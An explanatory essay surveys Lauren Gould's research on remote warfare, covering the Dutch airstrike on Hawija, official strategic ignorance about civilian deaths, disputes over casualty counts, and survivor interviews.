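# Lauren Gould's research on remote warfare and civilian harm

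## What remote warfare is, and why Gould expects it to make democracies readier to fight

Lauren Gould is Associate Professor in Conflict Studies at Utrecht University in the Netherlands. She studies the wars Western states fight from a distance, the harm those wars do to civilians, and the control parliaments and voters have over them. Her doctoral thesis, *The Global Justice Assemblage* (2016), was about international criminal law and the conflict in northern Uganda. In 2018 she and Jolle Demmers, who had co-supervised the thesis, founded the Intimacies of Remote Warfare programme at Utrecht. The name reflects their view that fighting from a distance also creates new and unforeseen forms of closeness. Utrecht University also lists her as leader of a project on algorithmic warfare and of a consortium of civil society groups that worked with the Dutch Ministry of Defence from 2020 to 2024.

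Remote warfare means fighting through air strikes, drones, special forces, contractors and trained local forces, while exposing few or none of the intervening state's own ground troops. Because the term depends on who runs the risk, it covers piloted jets that the enemy cannot reach as well as drones, and it includes training teams when the forces they train do the fighting.

Gould's main case is a Dutch airstrike on the Iraqi city of Hawija during the war against ISIS, the armed group that seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014. A US-led coalition that includes the Netherlands has fought ISIS there since that year under the name Operation Inherent Resolve. On the night of 2 to 3 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an ISIS car bomb factory in Hawija. The bombs set off the explosives stored inside, and this secondary explosion wrecked the surrounding district and killed dozens of civilians.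 In November 2019 the Dutch government publicly admitted that its aircraft had carried out the strike.

### The remote warfare paradox

By then, Gould and Demmers had begun to develop a general argument about wars of this kind. They state it most fully in *The Remote Warfare Paradox*, a chapter in a 2021 volume published by E-International Relations. They begin by sorting the reasons other scholars give for the shift to remote warfare into three groups.

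Some scholars point to risk aversion. Elected leaders fear military deaths more than autocrats do, because rising casualties reduce public support and the chance of re-election. The sociologist Martin Shaw, writing soon after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, argued that liberal democracies respond by transferring the risks of war to civilians and fighters on the other side. The end of conscription, with Vietnam as the turning point, had already shifted the danger from citizens at large to professional soldiers, and air strikes and drones then shifted it away from those soldiers too.

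Other scholars put technology first. Drones can work in hazardous places, need no training and go straight from the factory to the front, and a profitable arms race among technology companies keeps supplying them. A third group points to how states now organise their forces. The US general Stanley McChrystal argued in 2011 that it takes a network to defeat a network, and on this account Western armies have copied their enemies by fighting through small, loosely connected teams of special forces, intelligence officers and contractors, and increasingly through local troops whom those teams train. Demmers and Gould think the three explanations must be combined, but they rank risk aversion as the key driver.

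Demmers and Gould then turn to Immanuel Kant. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant argued that people will be very cautious about starting a war if they must fight it, pay for it from their own resources, repair the devastation and carry the debt afterwards. Liberal thinkers have taken this as a reason to expect restraint from democracies. Demmers and Gould reason that if these burdens make people cautious, a way of fighting that spares citizens from them should remove that caution. The paradox is that the sensitivity to casualties that pushed democracies towards remote warfare would end up making them more prone to war.

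The inference depends heavily on the first item in Kant's list. Bombing from the air still costs money, even if it costs less than an occupation. And since the end of conscription, most voters in Western states have run no personal risk in a ground war either. The remaining restraint on governments is voters' dislike of seeing their country's soldiers die, which is weaker than what Kant had in mind. How strong that dislike is, and whether support for force rises when those soldiers are not at risk, are empirical questions.

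The chapter also describes a second mechanism, which does not rely on Kant's argument. Remote operations are easier to hide, or to describe as something less than war, so parliaments and publics get fewer chances to object. Official claims that the strikes are precise add to the effect by making it harder to care about the people killed. Demmers and Gould illustrate this with one American and one Dutch case.

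The American case is the NATO bombing of Libya in 2011. Under the 1973 War Powers Resolution, a president must withdraw US forces from "hostilities" within 60 days unless Congress authorises them to stay, which Congress had little interest in doing. Lawyers for the Obama administration argued that the campaign did not amount to hostilities because it involved no sustained fighting or exchanges of fire, no US ground troops, and no US casualties or serious threat of them. By this reasoning, sustained bombing of a foreign government's forces did not legally count as hostilities because the Americans doing it were safe. In 2019 the Trump administration could say the same of refuelling jets and sharing intelligence for the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen.

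In the Dutch case, parliament allowed the foreign ministry in 2015 to give non-lethal aid to armed groups in Syria fighting ISIS and the Assad government. Parliament required that the aid go only to "moderate" groups that respected international humanitarian law, that it stop at once if a group turned out not to meet this standard, and that the ministry update parliament frequently. In 2018 the newspaper *Trouw* revealed that the ministry had supplied more than 22 groups with pick-up trucks, laptops and uniforms worth 25 million euros. According to *Trouw*, the groups had used the aid for lethal purposes, and the ministry knew that several of them abused human rights. The Dutch public prosecutor had labelled one of the groups, Jabhat al-Shamiya, a terrorist organisation. When members of parliament demanded answers, the ministry declared the programme classified.

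Both cases show governments escaping scrutiny. The Libyan case shows it more clearly, because the legal argument itself was that Americans were not at risk. Neither case shows a democracy starting a war that it would otherwise have avoided. The bombing of Libya was already under way when the 60-day limit approached, so the lawyers' reasoning prolonged an existing war. In the Syrian case, parliament did vote and lost control only afterwards. Demmers and Gould "foresee" and "conjecture" that liberal democracies will become more war-prone, and they offer no count of wars before and after the shift to remote warfare.

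They propose a procedural remedy and do not want more soldiers to die so that voters will pay attention. They argue that "hostilities" should mean inflicting harm, no matter who is at risk, and that any intervention that physically harms people should eventually come before parliament. They also warn of blowback, since people who cannot hit back at a distant attacker may turn to terrorism.

### The hunt for Joseph Kony

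The two halves of remote warfare are bombing and a Western state's use of local soldiers. Demmers and Gould's main study of the second is *An Assemblage Approach to Liquid Warfare* (2018), which examines the US-backed pursuit of Joseph Kony, commander of the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), a rebel group that began in northern Uganda. They use "assemblage" to mean a shifting combination of armies, governments and other actors that pursue a common project for different reasons. The study draws on online investigation and years of fieldwork in east Africa.

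The operation, named Observant Compass, ran from 2011 to 2017 under the US Africa Command. Demmers and Gould (2018) write in *Liquid Warfare* that 100 American special forces trained roughly 3,000 African Union troops to hunt a group that was already in serious decline, with an estimated 250 armed fighters left. They conclude that the deployment never matched the threat. But it gave the United States a string of small bases in Uganda, South Sudan, the Democratic Republic of Congo and the Central African Republic that served as hubs for surveillance, airlift and intelligence. In their reading, the manhunt was a cover, and the command gained the ability to monitor and disrupt possible risks to US interests across the region.

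The intervention harmed people who lived there. African Union soldiers reportedly looted and preyed on locals, and the militarisation of the area brought retaliatory attacks on civilians. Military elites used their alliance with the Americans to secure undemocratic governments. Demmers and Gould write that nobody has been held accountable for the lives lost. They call this form of intervention "liquid warfare" because the intervening state seeks access and the means to disrupt an enemy while avoiding holding territory and the duties of government that come with it. The state can then shift its attention elsewhere, as the US later did to the Sahel.

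Daniel Moriarty of the US Military Academy at West Point gives the same dates and about the same size of force in *Operation Observant Compass and the Hunt for Joseph Kony*, so the numbers are not in much doubt. But he classes the operation as a humanitarian intervention against an elusive enemy in the borderlands of three countries, which points to a weakness in inferring motive from the numbers. Twelve soldiers for every rebel looks excessive for winning a battle, but less so for finding a few scattered bands in a very large area. The United States did build bases, but it is harder to establish from the outside whether it went in order to get them or built them because the search required them.

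This study and the later chapter also give different reasons for the shift to remote warfare. In 2018 Demmers and Gould argued that risk aversion, technology and networks do not go deep enough as explanations, and that interventions have changed because powerful states no longer want to control territory. In 2021 they called risk aversion the key driver. The two accounts can coexist, but they differ on how much voters matter. If fear of casualties drives the change, voters matter a great deal, whereas states that have simply lost interest in holding ground would fight this way whatever voters thought about casualties.

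### Objections to the concept

Libya was a bombing campaign, the Syrian aid was a shipment of pick-up trucks, and the Kony hunt was a training mission. Vladimir Rauta, a political scientist at the University of Reading, doubts that one concept should cover such a range. In *A conceptual critique of remote warfare* (2021), he calls remote warfare "more of a trendy term than a robust concept" and argues that the literature has yet to explain what it consists of. Without a definition, he says, nobody can tell what the term adds to older ones. Researchers on proxy war, for instance, already study states that arm and train others to fight.

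The opening chapter of the E-International Relations volume in which the paradox appeared describes remote warfare as the most common form of military engagement by states in this century. Biegon, Rauta and Watts (2021), in *Remote warfare – Buzzword or Buzzkill?*, class such statements as overstatements that no one has yet tested. They find that some writers use the term for warfare with weapons that kill from afar, while others use it for anything that keeps a state's conventional ground forces away from the front, including military aid. It is also uncertain whether remote warfare is new. Watts and Biegon (2019), in *Conceptualising Remote Warfare*, report that some historians trace the practice to British air power between the world wars. They also quote Demmers and Gould, who described the naming of new kinds of war as "something of a coining contest" before proposing their own term,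 "liquid warfare".

Rubrick Biegon and Tom Watts still defend the term, and they edited a journal issue with Rauta to debate it. They argue that a buzzword can be a useful starting point, since this one has brought together researchers on drones, contractors and military training who would otherwise not have discussed their work with each other. Other contributors to the issue try to supply the missing definition. Stoddard and Toltica, who study the Saudi and Emirati intervention in Yemen, define remote warfare as a set of practices that share the aim of getting military results without large ground deployments. McDonald gives up on defining a distinct category of war and instead describes a family of related problems of legitimacy. Watts and Biegon themselves use "remote" to mean the public's psychological detachment from the violence, which varies in degree.

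That last definition would weaken the argument, even though it seems to fit the paradox. If remote warfare is war from which the public feels detached, then the public's indifference is true by definition, and there is nothing to investigate. Demmers and Gould avoid this circularity by defining remote warfare by the exposure of troops, which leaves open whether the public neglects wars that keep troops safe.

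Biegon and colleagues report that Trenta separates remoteness, the physical distance between combatants, from covertness, the degree to which a government hides its actions. Of Demmers and Gould's examples, the Libyan campaign was remote but entirely public. Classification shut parliament out of the Syrian aid programme, and a government can classify a ground operation too. Demmers and Gould tend to treat distance and secrecy as a single problem. The two often occur together, but a parliament that wanted to regain control would need different rules for each.

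### Evidence on low-risk force

Gould's claim that remote warfare will make democracies readier to fight contains at least two predictions that others have tested, mostly for drones. The predictions are that when a country's own soldiers are safe, the public will support force more readily and leaders will use it more readily.

Early experiments favoured the first prediction. According to Lawfare, the political scientist James Igoe Walsh recruited 1,248 people in the United States over the internet and randomly assigned each of them a version of a made-up news story, varying the weapon, the chance of success and the likelihood of civilian deaths. In what appears to be his account of the results, published in The American Prospect, mean support fell when the story mentioned military casualties and rose noticeably when drones could replace soldiers. The respondents came from a convenience panel,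 so the figures do not measure American opinion as a whole, but random assignment can still show what changes people's support. *Prone to Drone*, a Purdue University dissertation based on experiments that varied the amount and type of risk, similarly found that people saw drones as less risky than ground forces and that this raised their support for military action. Walsh and Schulzke were more guarded in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), which reported a longer series of experiments and described the effects as "important but nuanced".

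Walsh later found a flaw in this kind of design. Leaders may pick drones for conflicts in which ground troops would be in special danger, so respondents who read that the government has chosen drones can draw conclusions about the conflict, and those conclusions may affect their answers. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, therefore replicated and extended the earlier design in three new survey experiments, in which respondents were meant to believe that the weather had decided between drones and ground troops. The difference in support between the two disappeared.

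This is a problem for the paradox. Kant's reasoning, turned around, requires that removing risk itself weakens the restraint, and the cleanest test of that step found no effect. But the participants were Americans judging a single imaginary attack, and the comparison was between drones and ground troops, whereas the Dutch flew crewed jets over Hawija. The experiments also don't test the chapter's second mechanism. Researchers have to tell people about an attack before asking what they think of it, while Demmers and Gould are partly worried about operations that people never hear of.

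The evidence on leaders supports this argument better. In *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019), Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist who also commands a US Air Force reserve squadron, asked whether drones lead states to use force more often in a crisis, and whether the crisis then gets worse. He combined surveys of civilians and soldiers with historical cases and with wargames for 28 current and former US military personnel and defence civilians. In the games, teams of three to five acted as planning cells in a dispute between two invented Central Asian states. He concluded that drones do lead states to use force more often, because they remove the risk of casualties and the political damage that follows. The games are the weaker part of his evidence for this, because he varied the type of aircraft at random only in the scenarios about responding to an intruder or a shootdown. In the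 scenarios about launching a mission, the teams chose between a crewed aircraft and a drone, so their choices show which one officers prefer for a risky task but not whether they would have launched the mission without a drone.

Lin-Greenberg's answer to the second question challenges the more pessimistic half of the paradox. Drawing on wargames, surveys and the American and Israeli record, he argues in *The Remote Revolution* (2025) that drones make clashes more frequent but less likely to escalate. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia denied losing any aircraft and did not visibly retaliate. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet and the pilot died. Russia bombarded Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, sent warships to the Mediterranean and announced sanctions. Lin-Greenberg told MIT News that countries are widening "the range of situations in which leaders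 are willing to deploy military force", and he warns of moral hazard, meaning that leaders who see little risk in using force will use it more.

So there is support for the claim that low risk makes leaders readier to act, but much less for the claim that voters stop being cautious once soldiers are safe. Lin-Greenberg's reassuring finding about escalation also does not easily apply to the wars Gould studies, because he looks mainly at crises between states, where the side that has lost only a machine holds back. ISIS was in no position to trade such incidents with the coalition over Iraq, and a war can stay contained for the states that wage it while destroying the city where it is fought.

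Walsh was surprised to find in his first study that the possibility of civilian deaths reduced support more than anything else did, including American military casualties. He later argued in *Precision Weapons, Civilian Casualties, and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh 2013) that precision weapons raise people's expectations, so they tolerate civilian deaths less when such weapons cause them. People who respond this way still care about the people their government bombs. But the respondents learned about the civilian deaths from a news story they were given, whereas the Dutch public waited more than four years after the strike on Hawija for its government to confirm whose aircraft had dropped the bombs.

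## What official statements about civilian deaths show

Between the strike on Hawija in June 2015 and the government's admission in November 2019, members of parliament and journalists repeatedly asked Dutch ministers whether Dutch bombs had killed civilians in Iraq. In *Strategic ignorance and the legitimation of remote warfare* (2021), Gould and Nora Stel, a conflict researcher at Radboud University in Nijmegen, studied how officials answered. They found that officials mostly claimed, in one way or another, not to know about civilian casualties. The official account moved from denial to secrecy and then to strategic ignorance, which means not knowing something, or claiming not to know it, because ignorance is useful.

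### Denial, secrecy and ignorance

On 23 June 2015, within three weeks of the strike, the government told parliament that, as far as it then knew, the Netherlands had played no part in any civilian casualties from air strikes in Iraq. But according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2019), a timeline written for parliament, officials had told the defence minister on 9 June that US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters that directed the campaign, found it credible that civilians had died in the strike. The ministry received Centcom's written report on 15 June.

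The coalition took a similar position. Chris Woods, director of the monitoring group Airwars, reported at the time that the coalition denied having seen evidence of civilian deaths in Hawija and said responsibility for any that had occurred lay "squarely" with ISIS (Woods, 2015).

By August 2015, Airwars had reported 70 alleged civilian deaths and mentioned other accounts of 150. A Socialist member of parliament asked whether the Dutch were involved. On 28 August the foreign and defence ministers replied that the cabinet did not comment on specific cases, for operational reasons and for security at home. Ministers later described an attack on a car bomb factory that had very likely caused civilian casualties, but they did not name the town. Airwars and journalists asked whether the town was Hawija and got no answer.

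Ank Bijleveld, who became defence minister in 2017, defended this silence in a ministry letter of 4 November 2019. She argued that publishing the place, date and number of deaths during the campaign would have endangered pilots and their families, helped ISIS understand how the coalition worked and increased the risk of attacks in the Netherlands. The danger to pilots was real, since ISIS had captured a Jordanian F-16 pilot in December 2014 and burned him alive. But when Dutch jets were again flying over Iraq and Syria in 2018, the ministry judged it safe to publish weekly overviews of their missions, locations, targets and weapons. In April 2018 it still withheld the place and date of the strikes that had probably killed civilians. Bijleveld's remaining argument, that jihadists could use civilian deaths for propaganda and recruitment, is a reason to keep quiet about the deaths themselves.

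The same letter named Hawija, after the broadcaster NOS and the newspaper *NRC* had traced the strike to the Dutch air force. Bijleveld wrote that about 70 people had died, a figure Centcom had taken from public sources. She said the dead included both ISIS fighters and civilians, and that nobody could establish the ratio afterwards. Gould and Stel point out in The Conversation that the ministry had earlier claimed that only Centcom had the authority and capacity to establish whether civilians had died. When Centcom then acknowledged that the 70 were civilians, Bijleveld argued that even Centcom could not know, because of "the difficulty of distinguishing retrospectively between IS fighters and civilians".

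Bijleveld's predecessor recalled telling the foreign minister in June 2015 about the secondary explosion and the inquiry into possible civilian deaths, and thought she had probably told prime minister Mark Rutte as well. On 27 November 2019 Rutte said, in Utrecht University's published translation, "I do not have a memory of being told". He did not rule out that the conversation had taken place. His statement is very hard to refute, because even a written record of the conversation would not prove that he remembered it.

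The three positions overlap more than Gould and Stel's sequence suggests. The denial of June 2015 already included the reservation "as far as known", and when ministers pleaded ignorance in late 2019, the Centcom reports on Hawija were still classified. The sequence works better as a description of which position officials relied on most at each stage.

### Why ignorance lasts longer

Gould and Stel explain the purpose of these statements with the French philosopher Michel Foucault's term "regime of truth". A regime of truth is a society's way of deciding what counts as true: which methods it trusts, whose word it accepts and how it treats people who disagree. One can use the term to ask who has the power to establish the facts about who died in Hawija without denying that those facts exist.

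Demmers, Gould and Snetselaar (2020) had already applied the idea to the coalition in *Perfect war and its contestations*. The coalition's analysts decided whether civilians had died, using the military's own aerial images. Officers who dissented risked punishment. In 2019 the French colonel François-Régis Legrier published an article arguing that the heavy use of air power in Syria could lead to a resurgence of ISIS. The journal took the article down, and General François Lecointre told the French parliament that he had personally wanted Legrier punished.

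Gould and Stel describe the regime of truth around remote warfare as the belief that it is riskless, precise and caring towards civilians. Civilian deaths threaten that belief, and they argue that ignorance protects it for longer than denial or secrecy can. Evidence can disprove a denial, as the Centcom report of 15 June did once it became known. Secrecy eventually loses its justification. Bijleveld herself wrote that the details no longer posed a direct risk to operations or personnel once the Dutch F-16s had stopped flying at the end of 2018. But a claim that nobody can know what happened can be maintained indefinitely, and it becomes easier to defend as witnesses move away and memories fade. It also removes the reason for an inquiry, since there is little point in investigating what nobody can find out.

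This protection still has a limit. It works only as long as nobody outside the government produces a credible count.

### Two ways of counting the dead

The military counts civilian deaths mainly from the air. After a strike, Dutch pilots used their aircraft's sensors to check the target and look for unintended damage, and their unit studied the images after the flight. When someone reported civilian deaths, a small team of coalition analysts compared the report with flight logs, strike records and aerial images, and judged whether it was credible.

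Aircraft cameras can show that a building has collapsed, but usually not who was inside. The summary of the US investigation into Hawija, *CIVCAS at Al Hawijah ISIL VBIED Factory* (2015), lists 136 destroyed buildings and another 127 with severe damage, but describes civilian casualties only as "probable".

Airwars researchers start with local news, social media posts, photographs and videos from the ground. They compare these with satellite images to find the exact location, and grade how well the sources support each claim. For Hawija, Airwars gathered 65 sources, including reports by Reuters and the Kurdish outlet Rudaw, and a satellite image taken on 5 June that shows the blast area. It first estimated 70 civilian deaths and later raised this to 85 after researchers interviewed survivors. But Airwars also works from a distance and can miss deaths that nobody reports, and some of the Hawija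 footage came from ISIS, which wanted to discredit the coalition.

Official and independent counts of civilian deaths differed widely for the battle for the Syrian city of Raqqa, fought from June to October 2017. Demmers and colleagues write that American, British and French forces carried out more than 40,000 air and artillery strikes there. The coalition at first acknowledged 23 civilian deaths and refused to investigate on the ground. Airwars and Amnesty International then recruited more than 3,000 online volunteers to trace the city's destruction, while Amnesty's Donatella Rovera led two years of investigations on the ground. They recorded more than 1,600 civilians reportedly killed, and the coalition later acknowledged 159. Airwars and Amnesty could name 641 of the dead, about four times the number the coalition accepted. The rest of their total is less certain.

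The gap for the whole campaign is similar. Christiane Wilke, a professor of law and legal studies at Carleton University, gives the latest totals in the June 2026 article *Voice, Hierarchies of Credibility, and Civilian Harm in US Military Assessments*. Wilke reports that the coalition has acknowledged 1,457 civilian deaths, while Airwars estimates between 8,263 and 13,359. The coalition has therefore acknowledged 11 to 18 per cent of the deaths Airwars estimates. In 2021 Gould and Stel described the share as "just over 10%", which was correct only for the top of Airwars' range.

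Wilke attributes most of the gap to how the two sides weigh evidence, though they also do not always agree on who is a civilian. She studied US military records and found that about 75 per cent of the allegations the military judged credible had come from its own personnel, who had seen signs of civilian casualties on video. Assessors usually dismissed reports from local media and social media. In one case, a Facebook page paid tribute to Riad Ahmed Rzeyk and reported that he had died with his wife and four children when a bomb hit their house by mistake. The assessors closed the case because the report came from "a single, low-quality source".

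Assessors were more likely to believe Western witnesses. In October 2016 the crew that struck a building in Fasitiyah, Iraq, saw no civilians before the attack and no sign of casualties after it. Eight days later an American aid worker reported that an airstrike had killed eight civilians. The assessors reviewed the case again and accepted that the strike had more likely than not killed them.

Airwars told the Dutch parliament that its referrals had prompted more than 70 per cent of the coalition's investigations into civilian harm. Together with Wilke's figure, this suggests that most allegations came from outside the military, but most of the accepted ones came from inside it. Some difference is to be expected, because aircrews report only cases in which they have already seen something, and the two percentages come from different sets of records. Even so, the pattern is hard to reconcile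 with an assessment process that treats military and outside evidence equally.

### The claim of precision

In August 2017, during the battle for Raqqa, the Airwars journalist Samuel Oakford wrote in *Foreign Policy* that the United States was in denial about the civilians it was killing in Syria. Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, then the coalition's commander, replied in the same magazine two weeks later. He called Airwars' claims "hyperbolic", said its assertions often lacked factual support and helped ISIS, and challenged anyone to find a more "precise air campaign in the history of warfare".

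Townsend's claim is about whether weapons hit their targets, which the number of dead civilians cannot settle by itself. In Hawija, the Dutch bombs hit the factory, and the explosives inside it destroyed the neighbourhood. Accurate strikes can still kill a very large number of civilians if the military misjudges what or who is in the target area. Offering accuracy as proof that a campaign spares civilians is therefore misleading, especially when the military's way of counting overlooks people who die indoors. Rovera also disputed that the weapons used in Raqqa were accurate, since the coalition fired large amounts of notoriously inaccurate artillery there.

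Demmers and colleagues have a different objection, which would stand even if Townsend were right. They argue that a dispute about precision turns political questions into technical ones. People ask how the coalition can aim or count better, and stop asking how ISIS arose or whether destroying cities will make anyone safer. They think groups like Airwars unintentionally help to perfect the image of a clean war. The coalition first attacked Airwars' figures and cut off contact after a critical *New York Times* investigation in November 2017. It later resumed contact, and by 2019 the Pentagon was inviting Airwars to discuss its procedures and possible payments to victims. Demmers and colleagues see this as co-option, because the military gained credibility while still rejecting about 90 per cent of the allegations.

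That judgement seems too harsh on the monitors. A person can oppose a war and also want an accurate count of its victims, and the count gives opponents some of their best evidence. Without the work of Airwars and Amnesty, the official figure for Raqqa might still be 23. But a more accurate count does not, by itself, make anyone answer for the deaths.

### Was the ignorance feigned?

Gould and Stel write of "feigned and imposed ignorance". Public statements can show that ignorance was useful to officials, but showing that it was feigned requires evidence of what they knew when they spoke. Officials said they did not know whether civilians had died or how many, and the answer to whether they feigned ignorance differs between these two claims.

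When the government denied knowing of any civilian deaths, the ministry already had a Centcom report that described such deaths as credible. The denial may have been careless, but it can't be explained by a lack of information. In November 2019 Bijleveld took responsibility for the incorrect information parliament had received.

The officials have a better case on the number of deaths, because they probably did not know the exact toll in 2015. In a Dutch Ministry of Defence letter of 25 November 2019, Bijleveld explained that ISIS had controlled the whole area, so Centcom could neither confirm nor refute the press reports. Her earlier letter listed more general obstacles: investigators could not visit the sites, Muslim communities bury their dead very quickly, and population registers were incomplete. The UN mission in Iraq reported in January 2016 that it could not verify the number of civilian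 casualties in Hawija either.

It was also convenient, and the ministry did little to reduce it. Its own investigation examined whether the strike was lawful and whether anyone had made procedural errors. According to Airwars, the report concluded that civilian casualties were likely but that this "cannot be additionally proven". In August 2015 the International Committee of the Red Cross gave the Dutch embassy in Baghdad a confidential list of unconfirmed incidents and asked whether the Dutch were involved in any of them. One was an attack on Hawija on 4 June that had reportedly killed 170 civilians. Officials who left the question unanswered could remain genuinely uncertain. The ministry later said that it had been unclear whether the listed attack was the Dutch strike, and that it could not establish whether anyone had ever replied.

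By 2019 ISIS had lost the town, so the argument from ISIS control no longer applied. Three days after Bijleveld's letter, *NRC* reported that a local man known as Abu Louis had gone from house to house with volunteers and counted 62 dead, including 36 children and 13 women. The count needed checking because the Dutch Socialist Party, which was criticizing the government over Hawija, had initiated it. But it suggested that most of the dead were not fighters.

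The US military also appears to have had a working figure. In December 2018 the coalition's spokesman, Colonel Sean Ryan, wrote to Dutch reporters that the secondary explosions had "unfortunately killed 70 civilians". On 5 December 2019 the coalition first listed Hawija in its monthly casualty report but gave no death toll and withdrew Ryan's figure, saying it could not determine the exact number. Two weeks later, under questioning in the Dutch lower house (*Interpellatie-Karabulut*, 2019), Bijleveld said that Centcom had never established a number and had therefore left Hawija out of its total, which then stood at 1,347.

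Woods (2019) disputed this with a Pentagon graph that showed a sharp rise in civilian deaths in Iraq in the summer of 2015. After he removed Syrian incidents and those the coalition had confirmed too late for the graph, only Hawija, with 70 deaths, and two incidents with one injured person each remained, so only Hawija could explain the rise. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer in March 2020, the government blamed the late entry on an administrative error by the coalition and said that the graph showed deaths judged "more likely than not".

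US assessors accepted the eight deaths in Fasitiyah under a "more likely than not" standard. Bijleveld may have been right that Centcom never determined an exact number, but the Americans could still have had an estimate they considered good enough for their own statistics. She made the deaths unknowable by demanding more certainty than the military required elsewhere. Only internal documents can show whether she did this deliberately. The Sorgdrager committee later used such documents to examine what officials had known and withheld.

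The Pentagon gave a similar answer about a 2019 strike on the Syrian town of Baghuz. It acknowledged 80 deaths but said it could not determine how many were civilians, because women and children in ISIS sometimes took up arms. This supports Gould and Stel's suspicion that governments other than the Dutch use this argument.

### The US admissions on Yemen

By contrast, in its annual report to Congress in August 2026, the US Department of Defense accepted that two American attacks in Yemen in 2025 had killed 80 civilians at the port of Ras Isa and 68 at a detention centre. According to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026), the only comparable admission concerned 105 civilians killed in one strike in March 2017. The department also accepted five deaths in an attack in Yemen's capital, Sanaa. Airwars had referred all three Yemen cases to the military.

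The accepted figures are close to Airwars' figures, which were at least 84 for the port and three or four for Sanaa. Together, the accepted deaths make up about two thirds of the 224 or more civilian deaths that Airwars recorded in the seven-week campaign, a much larger share than in the war against ISIS. But Airwars recorded at least 30 incidents, and the United States accepted only three. The report also recognised no civilian harm from the 2025 strikes in Nigeria and Syria, and left out the attacks on alleged drug boats.

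These admissions weaken the claim that a military cannot count the dead in territory held by its enemy. The Houthis, the armed group the United States was bombing, control much of northern Yemen, including Sanaa, and the Americans still produced specific numbers. Congress has required this annual report since 2018, so the department could not decline to comment. The comparison with Hawija is imperfect, since most of the dead at Ras Isa were port staff, who are easier to identify as civilians than people living near an ISIS bomb factory. That could justify uncertainty about some of the dead in Hawija, but it does not explain why the coalition's entry gave no estimate.

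## What interviews with survivors in Hawija found

In 2019 the Dutch defence minister maintained that nobody could establish afterwards how many civilians had died in Hawija. In February 2021 a team of Dutch and Iraqi researchers began interviewing survivors of the strike. The results appeared in *After the Strike* (2022), by Gould, Demmers, Erin Bijl and Saba Azeem. Bijl and Azeem worked for PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that partnered on the research with Utrecht University and the Al-Ghad League for Woman and Child Care, an Iraqi group with an office in Kirkuk.

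### Whom the team asked

The team interviewed 119 victims and 40 key figures, including the mayor, held four focus groups and made field visits, according to Utrecht University's *Long-term effects of attack in Hawija by anti-ISIS coalition investigated*. Azeem said in Airwars' *Survivors of Hawijah call for justice* (2021) that 62 of the victims had lost relatives and the rest had suffered injuries or material damage. Gould explains in Utrecht University's *There is no such thing as ‘clean’ warfare* that she approached PAX because it had worked on civilian harm before and knew local organisations in Iraq. Her students later helped analyse the interviews.

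The team used these local contacts to look for people the strike had harmed. That is a sensible way to learn what kinds of harm an explosion causes, but it can't show how common each kind was in the town. PAX's *Summary of humanitarian needs in Hawija* (2025) reports, for instance, that at least 108 of the 119 had lost their source of income. Among residents picked at random, the share would almost certainly be lower.

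The researchers relied on survivors' accounts for the deaths. They cross-checked claims against surviving documents and physical damage, according to *After the Strike*, an entry in the Nuhanovic Foundation's reparations database. The interviewees were recalling a night six years earlier. People do not forget that a child died, but they can easily misremember when an illness began or why a business failed. Many interviewees also wanted compensation, which PAX campaigns for. In its 2025 statement *Committee Sorgdrager*, PAX called on the government to apologise and pay. The cross-checking is therefore important, though none of this makes the testimony false.

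### The death toll

The team concluded that the strike had killed at least 85 civilians, based on accounts from people who had lost someone in it. The older figure of 70 came from Iraqi media in the first days after the strike, including Rudaw, which reported that 26 children and 22 women were among the dead. Centcom also gave a figure of 70, but it drew that number from public sources, so it did not independently confirm the media reports.

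Other figures for Hawija are hard to compare because they cover different groups of people. In 2015, the head of Kirkuk's Arab Council gave a figure of 150 civilians dead and injured. The Dutch committee of inquiry, the Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija (2025), writes that the media at the time reported 70 to 150 dead, including ISIS fighters. Airwars lists 80 to 100 fighters reported killed in addition to the civilians, which would bring the total to at least 150. Abu Louis's door-to-door count of 62 was lower than the press figure. Comparing names would show how many of those 62 are also among the 85, but Airwars' public entry on the strike identifies only a handful of the dead.

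The researchers consider the count of 85 deaths too low. Machiko Kanetake, a legal scholar at Utrecht, notes in *Hawija airstrike: reverberating effects on civilians under international humanitarian law* that the figure rests on information from survivors who were in Hawija in 2021. Before the strike, many families fleeing other ISIS-held areas had stopped in the town, and some were sheltering in the industrial district. When a whole displaced family died there, nobody was left who could name them. ISIS also ran the hospital and often issued no death certificates, according to the Pulitzer Center's *No Accountability* (2022), a reporter's account of a visit to Hawija. PAX had heard of two mass graves but had not been able to visit them.

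Some of the bereaved had also left. *Community-level responses to harm* (2025), by PAX and the Iraqi relief foundation Ashor, recounts that Abdullah Rashid Saleh lost seven close relatives in the strike and later returned to Salah al-Din, the province he came from. A count based on interviews can also be too high, if two people report the same death under different names or describe a fighter as a civilian. But the known gaps mostly make the count too low, so "at least 85" is a fair description, even if nobody knows how much higher the true number is. People tend to drop the words "at least". In a 2026 debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the member Piri simply said that 85 civilians had died.

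The number of injured is less clear. Utrecht University reports hundreds of serious injuries, while PAX and Ashor report "dozens", some of them permanent. Abu Louis counted 822 wounded, 405 of whom the hospital had registered.

The team also estimated that the explosion damaged about 6,000 homes and 1,200 shops and businesses. The coalition's assessment on 3 June 2015 found 544 damaged buildings besides the 136 destroyed ones, and the total of 680 is about a ninth of the team's figure for homes alone. The two figures probably measure different things, because aerial images show collapsed roofs but can miss broken windows and cracked walls. Airwars has photographs of a damaged house more than a kilometre from the factory. Six thousand is believable as a count of homes with any damage, but it would be far too high for destroyed homes, of which Abu Louis found 70.

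### From a substation to a lost job

Most of *After the Strike* is about survivors. It distinguishes the direct harm of the explosion from its reverberating effects, meaning harm that an attack causes indirectly or later. In Gould's example, the explosion destroyed the town's power infrastructure, so wounded people could not get proper medical care. They could not leave for treatment elsewhere because ISIS held the town. Eight years later, she says, they were still unemployed because of their injuries.

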